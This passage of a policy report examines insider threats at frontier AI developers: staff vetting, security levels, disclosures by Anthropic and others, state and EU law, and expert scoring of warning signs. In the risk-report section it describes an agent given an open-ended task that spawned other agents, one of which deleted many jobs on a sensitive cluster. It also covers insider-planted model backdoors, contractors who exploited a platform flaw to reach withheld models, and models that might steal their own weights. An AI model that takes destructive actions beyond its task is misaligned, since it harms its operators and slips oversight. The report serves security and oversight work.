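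A simpler scheme has similar borderline cases. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes light screening for most foreign employees, a review of foreign ties for those who query unreleased models, and the strictest scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. The office manager falls into the first group and Reed into the second or third. The administrator's group depends on whether encrypted weights count as "raw".

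The assessors in these examples agree on the facts about each job but disagree over what counts as access and how much credit to give the company's other defences. The task force's framework document covers edge cases and might settle some of these disputes, but a company should also have its assessors record which assets they considered and which safeguards they assumed. Then, if the company later weakens the encryption, it will know to reassess the administrator's tier.

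### Whether private vetting can suffice

Thiergart and colleagues describe their tiers as the strongest approximation of a government clearance programme that a private company can feasibly run. They leave open whether that is strong enough for SL5. A company can call referees and check court records, but it has no general right to see what intelligence agencies know about an applicant's contacts.

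Employment law may further limit vetting. If a California employer pays an outside firm for an investigative report on someone, state law requires it to tell the person about the inquiry, get their written permission and offer them a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, according to Just Security. A candidate working for a foreign intelligence service could ask to read the company's suspicions. The same rules also protect honest candidates, who are far more numerous, from errors they would otherwise never find out about.

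In June 2026 a US presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would avoid disclosing secrets to candidates, but neither the company nor the employee could easily check whether the recommendation was sound.

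The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, in a later, unofficially hosted copy of the standard, gives developers two options. They can enter a formal partnership with the government, which it says offers the strongest assurance but may need new legislation, or they can use the private tiers on their own. It still lists whether private vetting is sufficient as an open question.

Screening is harder when many staff have foreign ties. According to figures quoted by Just Security, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A company that disqualified everyone with a foreign tie would lose much of its research staff. Just Security recommends looking at conduct and contacts, such as regular travel to a country of concern or continuing business there, instead of nationality. The standard's drafters have not yet decided what would count as equivalent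 screening for people who are not US citizens.

Even excellent vetting can miss insider threats. Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders turned harmful after they were hired. A rule about reporting foreign contacts works only if the employee reports them. The alleged attempts to recruit Abdulrahman Alfozan, for example, came over WhatsApp.

This is why the standard relies so heavily on two-person approval. If one custodian in 1,000 were hostile and custodians were paired at random, about one pair in a million would consist of two hostile people. The real figure would be higher, since one custodian might recruit the other, or a state might place both. The second person might also approve requests without reading them. Still, two-person approval does not require knowing anyone's intentions, and it probably protects better against a recruited insider than another round of interviews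 would. Private vetting alone looks too weak against the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop, but it is much less clear whether it would be enough when combined with the other controls.

### Sabotage and hidden backdoors

Security specialists distinguish between confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not have it) and integrity (preventing unauthorised changes). An insider could violate a model's integrity by planting a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model misbehave only in response to a certain trigger.

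Integrity has arguably received too little attention. RAND's 2024 report acknowledges its importance but excludes it, and omits training data poisoning from its list of attacks because poisoning is unlikely to help anyone steal weights. The 2026 report is about keeping insights secret. A developer could therefore score well on both of RAND's scales while an employee puts a backdoor in its next model. The backdoor might do harm wherever the developer's customers use the model, whereas theft would give a rival a copy of it.

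Many controls against theft also protect against sabotage. Two-person approval and limits on access can stop an engineer from altering a model as well as from copying it, and logs can help trace either act. SL3 already includes frequent checks of systems against a known good configuration, and the *SL5 Standard* allows only tested and cryptographically signed code to run next to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also name integrity as an objective and require companies to isolate outside data and screen it for poisoning attempts.

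Some of the strongest protections against theft do nothing against sabotage. A slow outgoing connection, for example, doesn't stop someone from altering a model in place. Screening outside data won't necessarily catch an employee who tampers with it after it has been screened. The *SL5 Standard* lets companies choose different building requirements depending on whether they are worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage, so two facilities built to the standard may protect against different threats.

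Integrity also affects the rating of jobs. An engineer who selects training data could do more lasting damage than Reed, even if she never touches the weights. An assessor who thinks only about theft might place her at SenL-2. Assessors should rate separately what each job allows someone to take and what it allows them to change, and use the higher rating.

Specialist opinion may be moving in this direction. Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5. It would include personnel security and cover malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft.

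### What a security level is evidence of

A security level is based on what experts expect a set of defences to achieve. It is useful because outsiders can check a developer's claims against a published list, and because the experts included people who have defended governments and AI companies against serious attacks. How reliable a developer's claim to have reached a level is depends on who checked it.

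Expert agreement on a design is weak evidence about how often it will stop an insider. Neither RAND nor the SL5 Task Force derived its levels by comparing thefts at companies with and without the recommended measures, and too few cases at AI developers are known for anyone to make that comparison yet. Many of the experts also work for the companies whose defences the levels describe. They know best what is practical, but they have an interest in requirements that their employers can afford.

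There is little to test yet at SL5, the top of the scale. The team writing the standard is still prototyping mock SL5 data centres with AI companies, according to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. It is also unclear who would certify a finished one. The draft standard lets a company's own security chief approve its facilities, but it also raises the question of whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

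Developers can obtain better evidence at lower security levels. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes tests in which an elite outside team plays an insider. A company could give the team a researcher's ordinary access without telling its monitoring staff, and see whether anyone stops the team before it reaches the weights. This would measure how well the defences worked on one occasion against people with the team's skills, but not how many real researchers would accept a bribe.

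## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Anthropic has said publicly which insiders it tries to stop, and the list leaves out anyone with access to the systems that process its model weights. The four risks Anthropic rated in February 2026 do not include harm by its own staff. California and New York require developers to have and follow a safety plan, but neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan.

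### Whom Anthropic tries to stop

Anthropic sorts the safeguards on its models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline. ASL-3 is for models that could give real help to someone planning a catastrophe, such as a person with a basic technical education who wants a biological weapon. The ASL-3 safeguards aim to make the model hard to misuse and to protect its weights from most thieves. Anthropic chose these safeguards for its own models, and ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3 despite the similar name.

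Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists the attackers that ASL-3 does not cover. They include "sophisticated insiders", about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and state programmes that specifically target the company, for example by compromising an insider. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their training. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Elsewhere, the report inconsistently lists sophisticated insiders and insiders with persistent access as separate groups, but people with persistent access are out of scope on either reading.

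Reed can read his company's weights, so he would be a sophisticated insider under this definition even if he had no idea how to hide a theft. The office manager would be within ASL-3's scope, but she would have to break into the weight store first. ASL-3 therefore excludes most of the people who could most easily steal the weights. The definition may also cover people outside the company, because Anthropic's models run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and some engineers there presumably have access to the machines that process the weights.

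Until May 2025, the exclusion was narrower, explicitly covering only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, a change it describes in its policy history as a minor revision. It released its first models with ASL-3 safeguards in the same month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A critic could say that Anthropic weakened its standard just before it had to meet it. Alternatively, Anthropic may have promised more in the old wording than it could deliver.

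Anthropic lists ten security controls, and several would hinder an insider like Reed, including two-person approval, limits on outgoing data and automated searches of the logs. But because of the exclusion, Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop him.

In October 2024 Anthropic also described plans for an insider threat programme, fake model weights to catch thieves, and sweeps for listening devices. It said the plans were non-binding and that many of the measures were already in place. It did not identify which ones, so the plans are weak evidence of what the company does today.

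Anthropic's position was unchanged in its second risk report, published in August 2026. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), sophisticated insiders are still out of scope, as are state attackers with new hacking methods. Anthropic added that no frontier developer is currently secure against either group. That may well be true, but Anthropic cannot easily inspect its competitors' defences, and the claim makes its own shortfall look more acceptable.

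### Staff and contractors without a rating

The February report rates four catastrophic risks: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. The ratings range from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic's rating of sabotage as "very low but not negligible" covers only sabotage by models, not by people such as disgruntled engineers. Its separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 also leaves out threats that involve intentional harm by people.

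The August report describes an incident involving contractors, who count as insiders under CISA's definition. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had reached model weights or customer data.

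Anthropic disclosed a larger problem in the same report. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, according to The Next Web, and only outside vendors had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the logging of what they would have caught. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

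These contractors had no access to the weights, and most of them probably only rated answers. But an insider risk assessment limited to employees would have left out all 50,000 of them.

### A promise that would include the chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a much stricter standard that would apply once AI can replace a company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic thinks every developer should then have to make a strong argument that its models would not significantly help even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" to cause a catastrophe. The standard explicitly counts the chief executive as an insider, which matters because a security team is badly placed to investigate someone it reports to.

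Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but does not commit to meeting it alone. It plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)", among other problems. As of October 2026, it aims to do this by 1 January 2027 and to finish broad security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also thinks its models could plausibly automate research as soon as early 2027, which might be before the security work is finished.

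The company redacts parts of these plans to keep information from attackers. But it gives every full-time employee the full version, so the redactions do little to keep the plans from an insider.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risk, the Preparedness Framework, covers threats from staff in principle. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to what developers should tell regulators, quotes the framework's requirement that safeguards withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)". The framework also requires extra security during development for any model that reaches OpenAI's highest risk category, Critical, even if the company never releases it.

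*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay by someone who also worked on that guide, points out two weaknesses in this rule. An internal model can be more dangerous than anything OpenAI has released without reaching Critical, and the details of the extra security are vague or missing. The principle shows that OpenAI considers staff a possible threat, but it is not a rating of how likely they are to do harm.

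Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes protections for important internal uses of AI where there is a significant risk of "the model undermining human control". This passage, which Delaney and colleagues also cite, is about misbehaving models, not employees.

Meta and xAI joined the other three companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Delaney and colleagues write that in these commitments, companies recognise both misbehaving models and insiders as threats. But a company can sign without publishing which staff it defends against or how it rates them.

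A company that publishes no rating of its staff may never have made one, or may have kept it confidential. Delaney and colleagues recommend giving regulators details about insiders in a separate confidential filing, so a careful company might publish almost nothing. OpenAI's security team found the recorder in the conference room and had a suspect within days, but no one could have predicted that from a sentence in the company's framework. An outsider who finds no rating should record the risk as unknown rather than assume the company's defences are weak. Anthropic's exclusion is better evidence because the company itself admits the gap.

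### Whether the industry has reached SL3

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes security at frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to RAND's SL3. The essay repeats RAND's definition of the level but does not check any company against the individual SL3 measures. It notes that some of Anthropic's controls go further. For example, Anthropic allows only approved software on employees' devices, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it does this through its network rather than the hardware that SL4 requires.

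The estimate looks too generous for insiders. A developer at SL3 should be able to stop a disgruntled employee, but Anthropic does not claim that it can stop the employees closest to its weights. If Anthropic is right that no other developer does better, the whole industry may fall short of SL3 on insider threats. However, its statement also covered state attackers, so another company might be able to stop insiders but not states.

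The essay's examples also count against the estimate. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor. A month earlier, the company had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Neither incident involved stolen weights, so they do not show that Anthropic would fail a full SL3 assessment.

A developer could be close to SL3 against criminal hackers but well below it against its own engineers. In an insider risk assessment, the SL3 estimate is best treated as one specialist's informed guess about the industry's security in general.

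### What an insider risk report would contain

Delaney and colleagues want regulators to receive better evidence. They are mainly concerned with models that companies use internally before release, or never release at all. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. During such a period, an employee may have a more capable model than any available to the public, sometimes without safety filters.

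Under this scheme, a developer would make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that using the model internally is acceptably safe. It would have to show only that internal use adds little to the risk from AI that is already public. The part of the argument about insiders covers their means, motive and opportunity.

| Factor | What supports the safety case | Evidence the developer would report |
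|---|---|---|
| Means | Internal models help a malicious insider little more than public ones do | Experiments on help with weapons, dangerous-capability scores compared with public models, whether models refuse harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | The company vets people thoroughly, deters misconduct and has flagged few of them | Background checks for high-risk jobs, all breaches of security rules, how the company handles concerns, how many people it has flagged |
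| Opportunity | Staff cannot easily do harm without being caught | How many people can use, retrain or copy each model, how many can use unfiltered versions, logging, approval rules, tests of insider attacks |

The evidence about means depends on how much more an internal model would help an employee than a model anyone can rent. If the internal model gives no more help with a cyberattack, it adds little to the danger, though the employee may still be dangerous. Delaney and colleagues warn that arguments of this kind are the most likely to fail over time, because each new model may be more capable than the last.

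Delaney and colleagues' evidence about motive is weaker. They treat a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety, provided the company vets people thoroughly. But if one company flags two people in a year and another flags forty, the first may have more trustworthy staff or may hardly be looking. To tell which, a regulator would need to know what each company looks for, how many staff it monitors, and what happened to the people it flagged. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that even excellent vetting cannot eliminate the risk and that foreign agents are hard to catch.

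Regulators can check opportunity more directly. They can ask how many people can copy the weights, and read the results of a test in which a security team plays an insider backed by a foreign intelligence service. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to become the most important part of the safety argument for AI models in the long run, since very capable models will have the means and often the opportunity. But people's motives are much harder to test, so a safety case for staff should rest mainly on opportunity.

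*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive computer cluster. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted many jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A malicious employee could have exploited the same gap in logging, perhaps without doing anything as noticeable. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

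Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report every quarter, or within 14 days if any of the three factors has become significantly worse. They also want companies to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain why they left out any of the listed evidence. With those explanations, a regulator could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

The scheme covers only harm that insiders do to internal models or through them, so it would not cover Linwei Ding's theft or the recorder at OpenAI.

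### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, have largely identical wording on frontier developers' safety plans. A developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Before it uses a model extensively inside the company, it must consider whether its safeguards are adequate. It must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

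SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". This includes theft and sabotage by staff.

Delaney and colleagues note, however, that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer could state in its plan that it does not defend against engineers with access to its weights, follow the rest of the plan, and arguably comply with the law. Publishing the plan still has some value because customers and legislators can read the admission and object.

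Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models must "protect against insider threats", which include models that steal their own weights or commit sabotage. They must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. A signatory that openly declined to defend against insiders would have a harder time arguing that it complied with the code.

The code binds only its signatories, and other companies must show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by other means. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duty to protect against insiders. The AI Act does not specify whether it covers models that a company uses only internally.

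The two systems also have different deadlines for reporting incidents. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. An employee's theft of trade secrets may not count as a safety incident, so these reports will not cover every insider case.

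### Protection for employees who report danger

SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company.

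This law could protect the employee who reported a skipped safety test if she worked on such risks and the company had promised the test in its published framework. She would have to report to one of the recipients the law lists, which do not include newspapers. A researcher like Reed might not hold a job that qualifies for this protection, though California's general whistleblower law could still cover him.

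Anthropic has its own policy against retaliation for reporting breaches of its safety policy. In February 2026 it added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The policy may encourage people to speak up sooner than the law would, but Anthropic can change it at any time.

A company should keep reports made through any of these channels out of the files it uses to rate staff. Otherwise employees would have good reason to stay silent.

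### Limits on vetting staff

Vetting faces legal limits beyond California's rules on background reports. Just Security notes that employers face various state laws on privacy and automated decisions. These could affect plans like Anthropic's to have AI search company records for worrying behaviour by insiders, especially if the results influence who keeps their access or their job. Federal law also generally prohibits discrimination based on national origin. Privacy law may limit what a company can tell a regulator about flagged employees, particularly if there are so few that they could be identified.

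Just Security suggests that Congress could override the California rules and similar state laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. This would make it easier to check candidates for foreign influence, but honest candidates would lose the protection those rules give them against errors.

### The dispute over foreign employees

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American developers from frontier models altogether, but dropped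 the idea after companies objected.

The case for restrictions starts from a long-standing US export rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A defence contractor can comply by restricting access to the relevant files, but an AI developer has a harder task because a model may produce controlled information on request, and nobody can be sure in advance which questions will lead to it. Supporters of restrictions can also argue that a hostile government may pressure its citizens through relatives at home, and that a private company is unlikely to find out.

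Just Security opposes a general ban, mainly because American developers depend on foreign researchers. It cites a survey in which 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China. China recruits such researchers, and if American companies forced them out, many would take their knowledge of training methods with them. A ban could therefore cause the loss of secrets it is meant to prevent.

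Just Security's alternative is a technology control plan, which export-dependent industries have used for decades. The company writes down who may see controlled technology and under what conditions, screens people according to the access they need, and trains them in the rules. An AI developer would also log employees' prompts and its models' outputs. Most foreign staff could then work normally, and the company would need export licences for only a few jobs.

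Chinese nationals would still be a difficult case. Citizens of some partner countries are covered by licence exceptions, but China has no comparable exception, and the rules on military technology include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security accepts that companies may have to keep these employees out of certain work, such as tests that try to get weapons information from a model, but would not bar them from using models in general.

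Graduated screening seems better than a ban because it focuses on the people who could do the most damage. A ban based on the export rules would also miss some of the cases its supporters worry about. Those rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so they would not have restricted Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room.

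## How experts choose and weigh warning signs

A company that rates individual employees has to decide which facts count as warning signs and how much each one matters. Specialists have drawn up lists of warning signs, mostly for governments and large companies, and asked experienced people how worrying each sign is. Models built from the answers predict experts' opinions moderately well, but the studies did not test whether the models predict theft.

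### Where the lists come from

Many indicators come from case files. For example, investigators of a sabotage case might learn from colleagues that the employee had complained about his boss for months. Once enough files contain a similar complaint, experts add "disgruntlement" to their list of indicators. *Identifying at-Risk Employees* (Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues, 2010) cites a 2005 study by Michelle Keeney and colleagues in which 85% of the insiders had a grievance before they attacked. Case files over-represent signs that somebody noticed, and investigators who know that an attack happened will look harder for a grievance than anyone did at the time.

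Published research adds signs that rarely appear in an investigator's notes, such as personality traits linked to misconduct at work. Greitzer, Imran and colleagues (2016), in *Developing an Ontology for Individual and Organizational Sociotechnical Indicators of Insider Threat*, combined research, case studies and official guidelines into a catalogue called SOFIT. They describe their approach as exhaustive and included most of the concepts they had come across, so the catalogue can contain signs that someone had written about but no one had tested.

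In expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists to rate each warning sign or to rank invented employees by risk, then use the answers to weight the signs. This is quick and needs no secret data. But the specialists learned much of what they know from the same case files and articles that the list of signs came from, so their ratings are not an independent check on it.

### The critical path

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in a journal published by the CIA, Shaw and Sellers arranged the signs found in case files into a rough sequence to describe how a troubled employee becomes dangerous.

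The path begins with predispositions a person brings to the job, such as psychiatric conditions, alcoholism, a difficult personality, a history of breaking rules, and ties to people with hostile or competing interests. Stressors such as debt, a death in the family or a bad performance review then put pressure on a vulnerable person. Next, the person shows concerning behaviour that colleagues can see, such as arguments, security violations or unreported foreign travel. The last element is the organisation's response, which can make matters worse if managers ignore the behaviour or react too harshly.

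Reed, the engineer whose company passed him over for promotion, has a stressor and some concerning behaviour (the angry messages) but no known predisposition. If nobody deals with his grievance, Shaw and Sellers would probably count that as a problematic response. The response is the most useful part of the model because it is the only element that a company fully controls. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose employer dismissed him for monitoring executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said afterwards that security staff had humiliated him. In another of their cases, the US Army took away Chelsea Manning's weapon after a violent episode but let her keep her access to classified information. An AI developer would repeat that mistake if it disciplined an engineer but overlooked his access to the model weights.

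The evidence for the path comes from people who were caught. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol, and another in which 80% of offenders had already come to their employer's attention. Neither figure shows how many loyal employees drink too much or argue with colleagues. Shaw and Sellers accept that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to cause harm, but they also write, less carefully, that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile acts. An assessor who believed this could overlook an engineer who seems content but wants to get rich. Linwei Ding, who stole Google's chip secrets, had business ambitions but, as far as is known, no obvious personal crisis.

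The categories are also very broad. Shaw and Sellers apply them to Benedict Arnold, the American general who changed sides in 1780, and he fits them well. Many other people would too, since few adults go several years without a stressor. Categories this broad can explain almost any betrayal after the fact without helping to identify who might commit the next one.

Shaw and Sellers suggest that analysts could assign points to each element and compare a person's total with those of known offenders, but they propose no point values. They admit that the ability to predict who will cause harm is "not well established", and present the path mainly as a way to assess people who have already attracted attention, which is a more modest task than screening a whole workforce. Shaw's later overview, *Implications of the critical pathway to insider risk for current personnel security*, also covers "crime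 scripts", the steps that past insiders took to carry out their acts. These may suit an AI developer better than the predispositions, because preparing to copy a model's weights involves actions that a security team can look for.

### Twelve behaviours at a national laboratory

The 2010 study by Greitzer and colleagues took place at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre. PNNL's staff were research scientists, who resemble an AI developer's staff more closely than soldiers or spies do.

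After talking to managers and personnel staff, the team chose twelve behaviours that a manager could observe, such as disgruntlement, disregard for authority, stress and absenteeism. Two personnel experts then estimated how common each behaviour was. Their first probabilities looked too high, so the team asked how many cases they would see each year among about 4,000 employees, which seemed to produce better answers. The experts estimated that 2.5% of staff were severely disgruntled in a given year and 10% were extremely self-centred. They also judged how much each sign should raise concern on its own, giving disgruntlement the highest weight (0.40) and self-centredness 0.18.

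The researchers put these estimates into a Bayesian network, a model that stores a probability of risk for every combination of signs. If nobody knows whether an employee shows a particular sign, the network relies on how common that sign is among staff. Twelve yes-or-no signs can combine in 2¹², or 4,096, ways, too many for the experts to judge one by one. They rated 110 combinations, and an algorithm filled in the rest.

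When the researchers compared the network with the same two experts' ratings of 61 cases, R² was 0.92. R² is the share of the variation in the experts' scores that a model accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect match. This result mainly shows that the network had learned to reproduce the judgments of the experts it was trained on.

For a harder test, ten other employees (nine personnel professionals and one line manager) each sorted 24 invented cases by level of concern. Their average scores, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, show why counting signs works badly:

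| Signs in the case | Number of signs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Disgruntlement, anger, disregard for authority | 3 | 89 |
| Disgruntlement, trouble accepting feedback, anger, confrontational behaviour, self-centredness | 5 | 85 |
| Disgruntlement, anger | 2 | 59 |
| Stress, personal problems | 2 | 9 |

The study defined disgruntlement as chronic discontent and anger problems as lasting rage or strong grudges. Two angry messages may not be evidence of either, so an assessor could be wrong to match Reed with the case that scored 59.

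The researchers trained the network on nine people's scores, used it to predict the tenth person's, and repeated this for all ten. Its predictions had an R² of 0.598, compared with 0.253 for a simple count of signs. But a plain weighted sum reached 0.592, so nearly all of the network's improvement over the count came from weighting the signs.

The test was also easier than it sounds. All ten people scored the same 24 cases, so the network had to predict a new person's opinion but was never tested on an unfamiliar combination of signs. The published data may also contain a mistake. The table of cases lists the same two signs for cases 2 and 13, disgruntlement and disregard for authority, yet their average scores were 66 and 17. If that isn't a misprint, the short story accompanying each case must have influenced people a great deal.

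Greitzer and colleagues noticed that the network gave clearly higher scores to anyone with at least one of five serious signs: disgruntlement, trouble accepting feedback, anger, disengagement and disregard for authority. They suggest that having any one of these signs could be a natural threshold for closer monitoring. By their experts' estimates, about 300 of the 4,000 employees would seriously disregard rules each year. If the five signs occurred independently, about 800 employees would show at least one. The number would be lower if the same people tended to show several signs, but a threshold that puts hundreds of scientists under closer watch does little to identify a thief.

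### SOFIT and its scoring models

IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, funded the development of SOFIT, a catalogue of Sociotechnical and Organizational Factors for Insider Threat. By 2019 the catalogue had grown to 271 factors about individuals and 49 about organisations, arranged in a tree of classes and subclasses. Its warning signs include both excessive socialising and social aversion.

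*Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure* (Greitzer, Purl and colleagues, 2019) describes how experts used the individual factors. Thirteen specialists, nearly all with more than a decade of experience, rated 202 indicators from 0 (no concern) to 100 (gravest concern). Seven of them then ranked 45 invented cases each, for a total of 315 rankings. Each case was only a list of two to five indicators, usually with no information about the person's job, so the experts were ranking how suspicious someone looked and could seldom consider how much harm the person could do.

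The researchers compared five ways of predicting the rankings. In the formulas, R is the predicted risk, xᵢ is 1 if indicator i is present and 0 if not, and Σ means the sum over all indicators.

| Model | Formula | Source of the weights | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | R = Σxᵢ = n | None: every indicator counts as one | 0.26 |
| Role count | R = Σk(i)xᵢ | One fitted weight for each role, such as "precipitating event" | 0.42 |
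| Sum of risk | R = Σrᵢxᵢ | The experts' 0–100 rating of each indicator | 0.48 |
| Class count | R = Σc(i)xᵢ | One fitted weight for each class of similar indicators | 0.54 |
| Regression | R = Σbᵢxᵢ | A separate fitted weight for each indicator | 0.76 |

One of the study's cases is an employee who has resigned, is extremely discontented, has set up a backdoor, has transferred a large amount of data and has reacted strongly to being disciplined. A second, invented employee shows five milder signs from the catalogue: he is late for meetings, manages his time badly, seeks excitement, socialises too much and rejects criticism. Counting the signs gives R = 5 for both. If experts rated the first employee's signs 50, 70, 95, 85 and 60, and the second's 25, 25, 30, 25 and 30 (these ratings are also invented), the sums would be 360 and 135, and the two employees would no longer be tied.

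Adding up ratings also has a weakness. Greitzer (2022) gives two of the 57 cases that experts ranked from most to least severe in a 2018 study. The numbers in brackets are the experts' actual ratings.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Big ego (59), callousness (56), manipulative (67) | Unusual hours on a work machine (35), failed attempts to use a privilege (78), manipulative (67) |
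| Count | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of ratings | 182 | 180 |
| Experts' ranking | 47th | 14th |

These people score about the same by both the count and the sum, but the experts did not find them equally worrying. Callousness adds little to what an assessor already suspects about someone with a big ego who manipulates people. The second person may be unpleasant too, but has also tried to do something on a computer that the system didn't allow.

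### What the classes add

SOFIT's classes help explain the difference. In the 2019 study, indicators about data transfers, network use and major security violations influenced the rankings most, with weights of 0.31 to 0.33. The two personality classes had weights of 0.02, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Their class-count model would therefore rate the first of the two cases as almost no risk, and the second much higher because of the failed attempts to use a privilege.

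Indicators that Greitzer and colleagues labelled as predispositions even appeared to make a case less worrying. The researchers sensibly explain that no case had more than five indicators, so a personality trait usually took the place of something worse, such as a deleted log.

The class model's R² of 0.54 overstates its lead over the simple sum (0.48), because the researchers fitted its 29 class weights to the rankings they were trying to predict, and extra weights always improve the fit. A standard correction for this lowers the 0.54 to about 0.49. In a separate analysis, adding class and role information to the sum raised R² from 0.484 to 0.525. The classes probably capture something about how experts think, but an assessor with a good set of individual ratings would gain little from them.

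The same problem is far worse for the regression, which Greitzer and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what such models could achieve. With about 200 weights and only 315 rankings, a regression could reach an R² of around 0.6 on random numbers. The R² of 0.76 is therefore not good evidence that a better formula can be found.

Experts also think most signs matter less as time passes. Greitzer reports that their concern about an indicator tended to fall slowly and steadily over the following months, though concern about personality traits started lower and was less likely to fade. On this view, Reed's missed promotion in March should count for less by the autumn if nothing else has happened. If a company never removed old entries from its files, its longest-serving staff would gradually come to look the most dangerous.

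### The Antwerp Delphi study

For *Evaluating insider threat indicators and mitigation measures* (2022), Reveraert and Sauer of the University of Antwerp asked a panel of experts to assess warning signs and the measures that organisations take against insiders. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts typically answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. David Charney of NOIR4USA took part, and his group describes the panel as worldwide. SOFIT's researchers, by comparison, recruited experts through their own contacts.

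Asking about signs and countermeasures together is a good idea, because a sign is worth recording only if the company can respond sensibly to it. The study defines an insider threat as intentional misuse of access or knowledge, so its indicators are not meant for identifying careless staff, such as an engineer who leaves a laptop on a train.

The Delphi technique is meant to bring opinions closer together, so experts who agree in the last round have not reached the same view independently. Some will have changed their minds because of a good argument, and others because they noticed that they were in the minority. The seven people who ranked SOFIT's cases worked separately, so any agreement among them did not come from seeing each other's answers.

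### Indicators proposed for AI developers

Proposals for AI developers borrow heavily from this older work. One online proposal, addressed to AI companies, chip makers and regulators, notes that narcissism, emotional coldness and similar traits correlate with deliberate insider harm. It advises against screening applicants for these traits, because people can hide them in an interview. Instead it recommends that colleagues check in with each other about money, relationships, mental health, substance abuse and changes in working hours or quality of work. It also suggests combining computer logs with personnel data such as travel, performance reviews and missed promotions.

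Some of these signs have much more support from experts than others, and most have an innocent explanation at a company racing to finish a model. The table also includes two technical signs for comparison.

| Sign | What the expert studies found | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism, coldness, manipulativeness | Worrying alone, but almost no effect on SOFIT's whole-case rankings | A very confident senior researcher |
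| Stress and personal problems | Second-lowest score of the 24 PNNL cases | A release deadline and a new baby |
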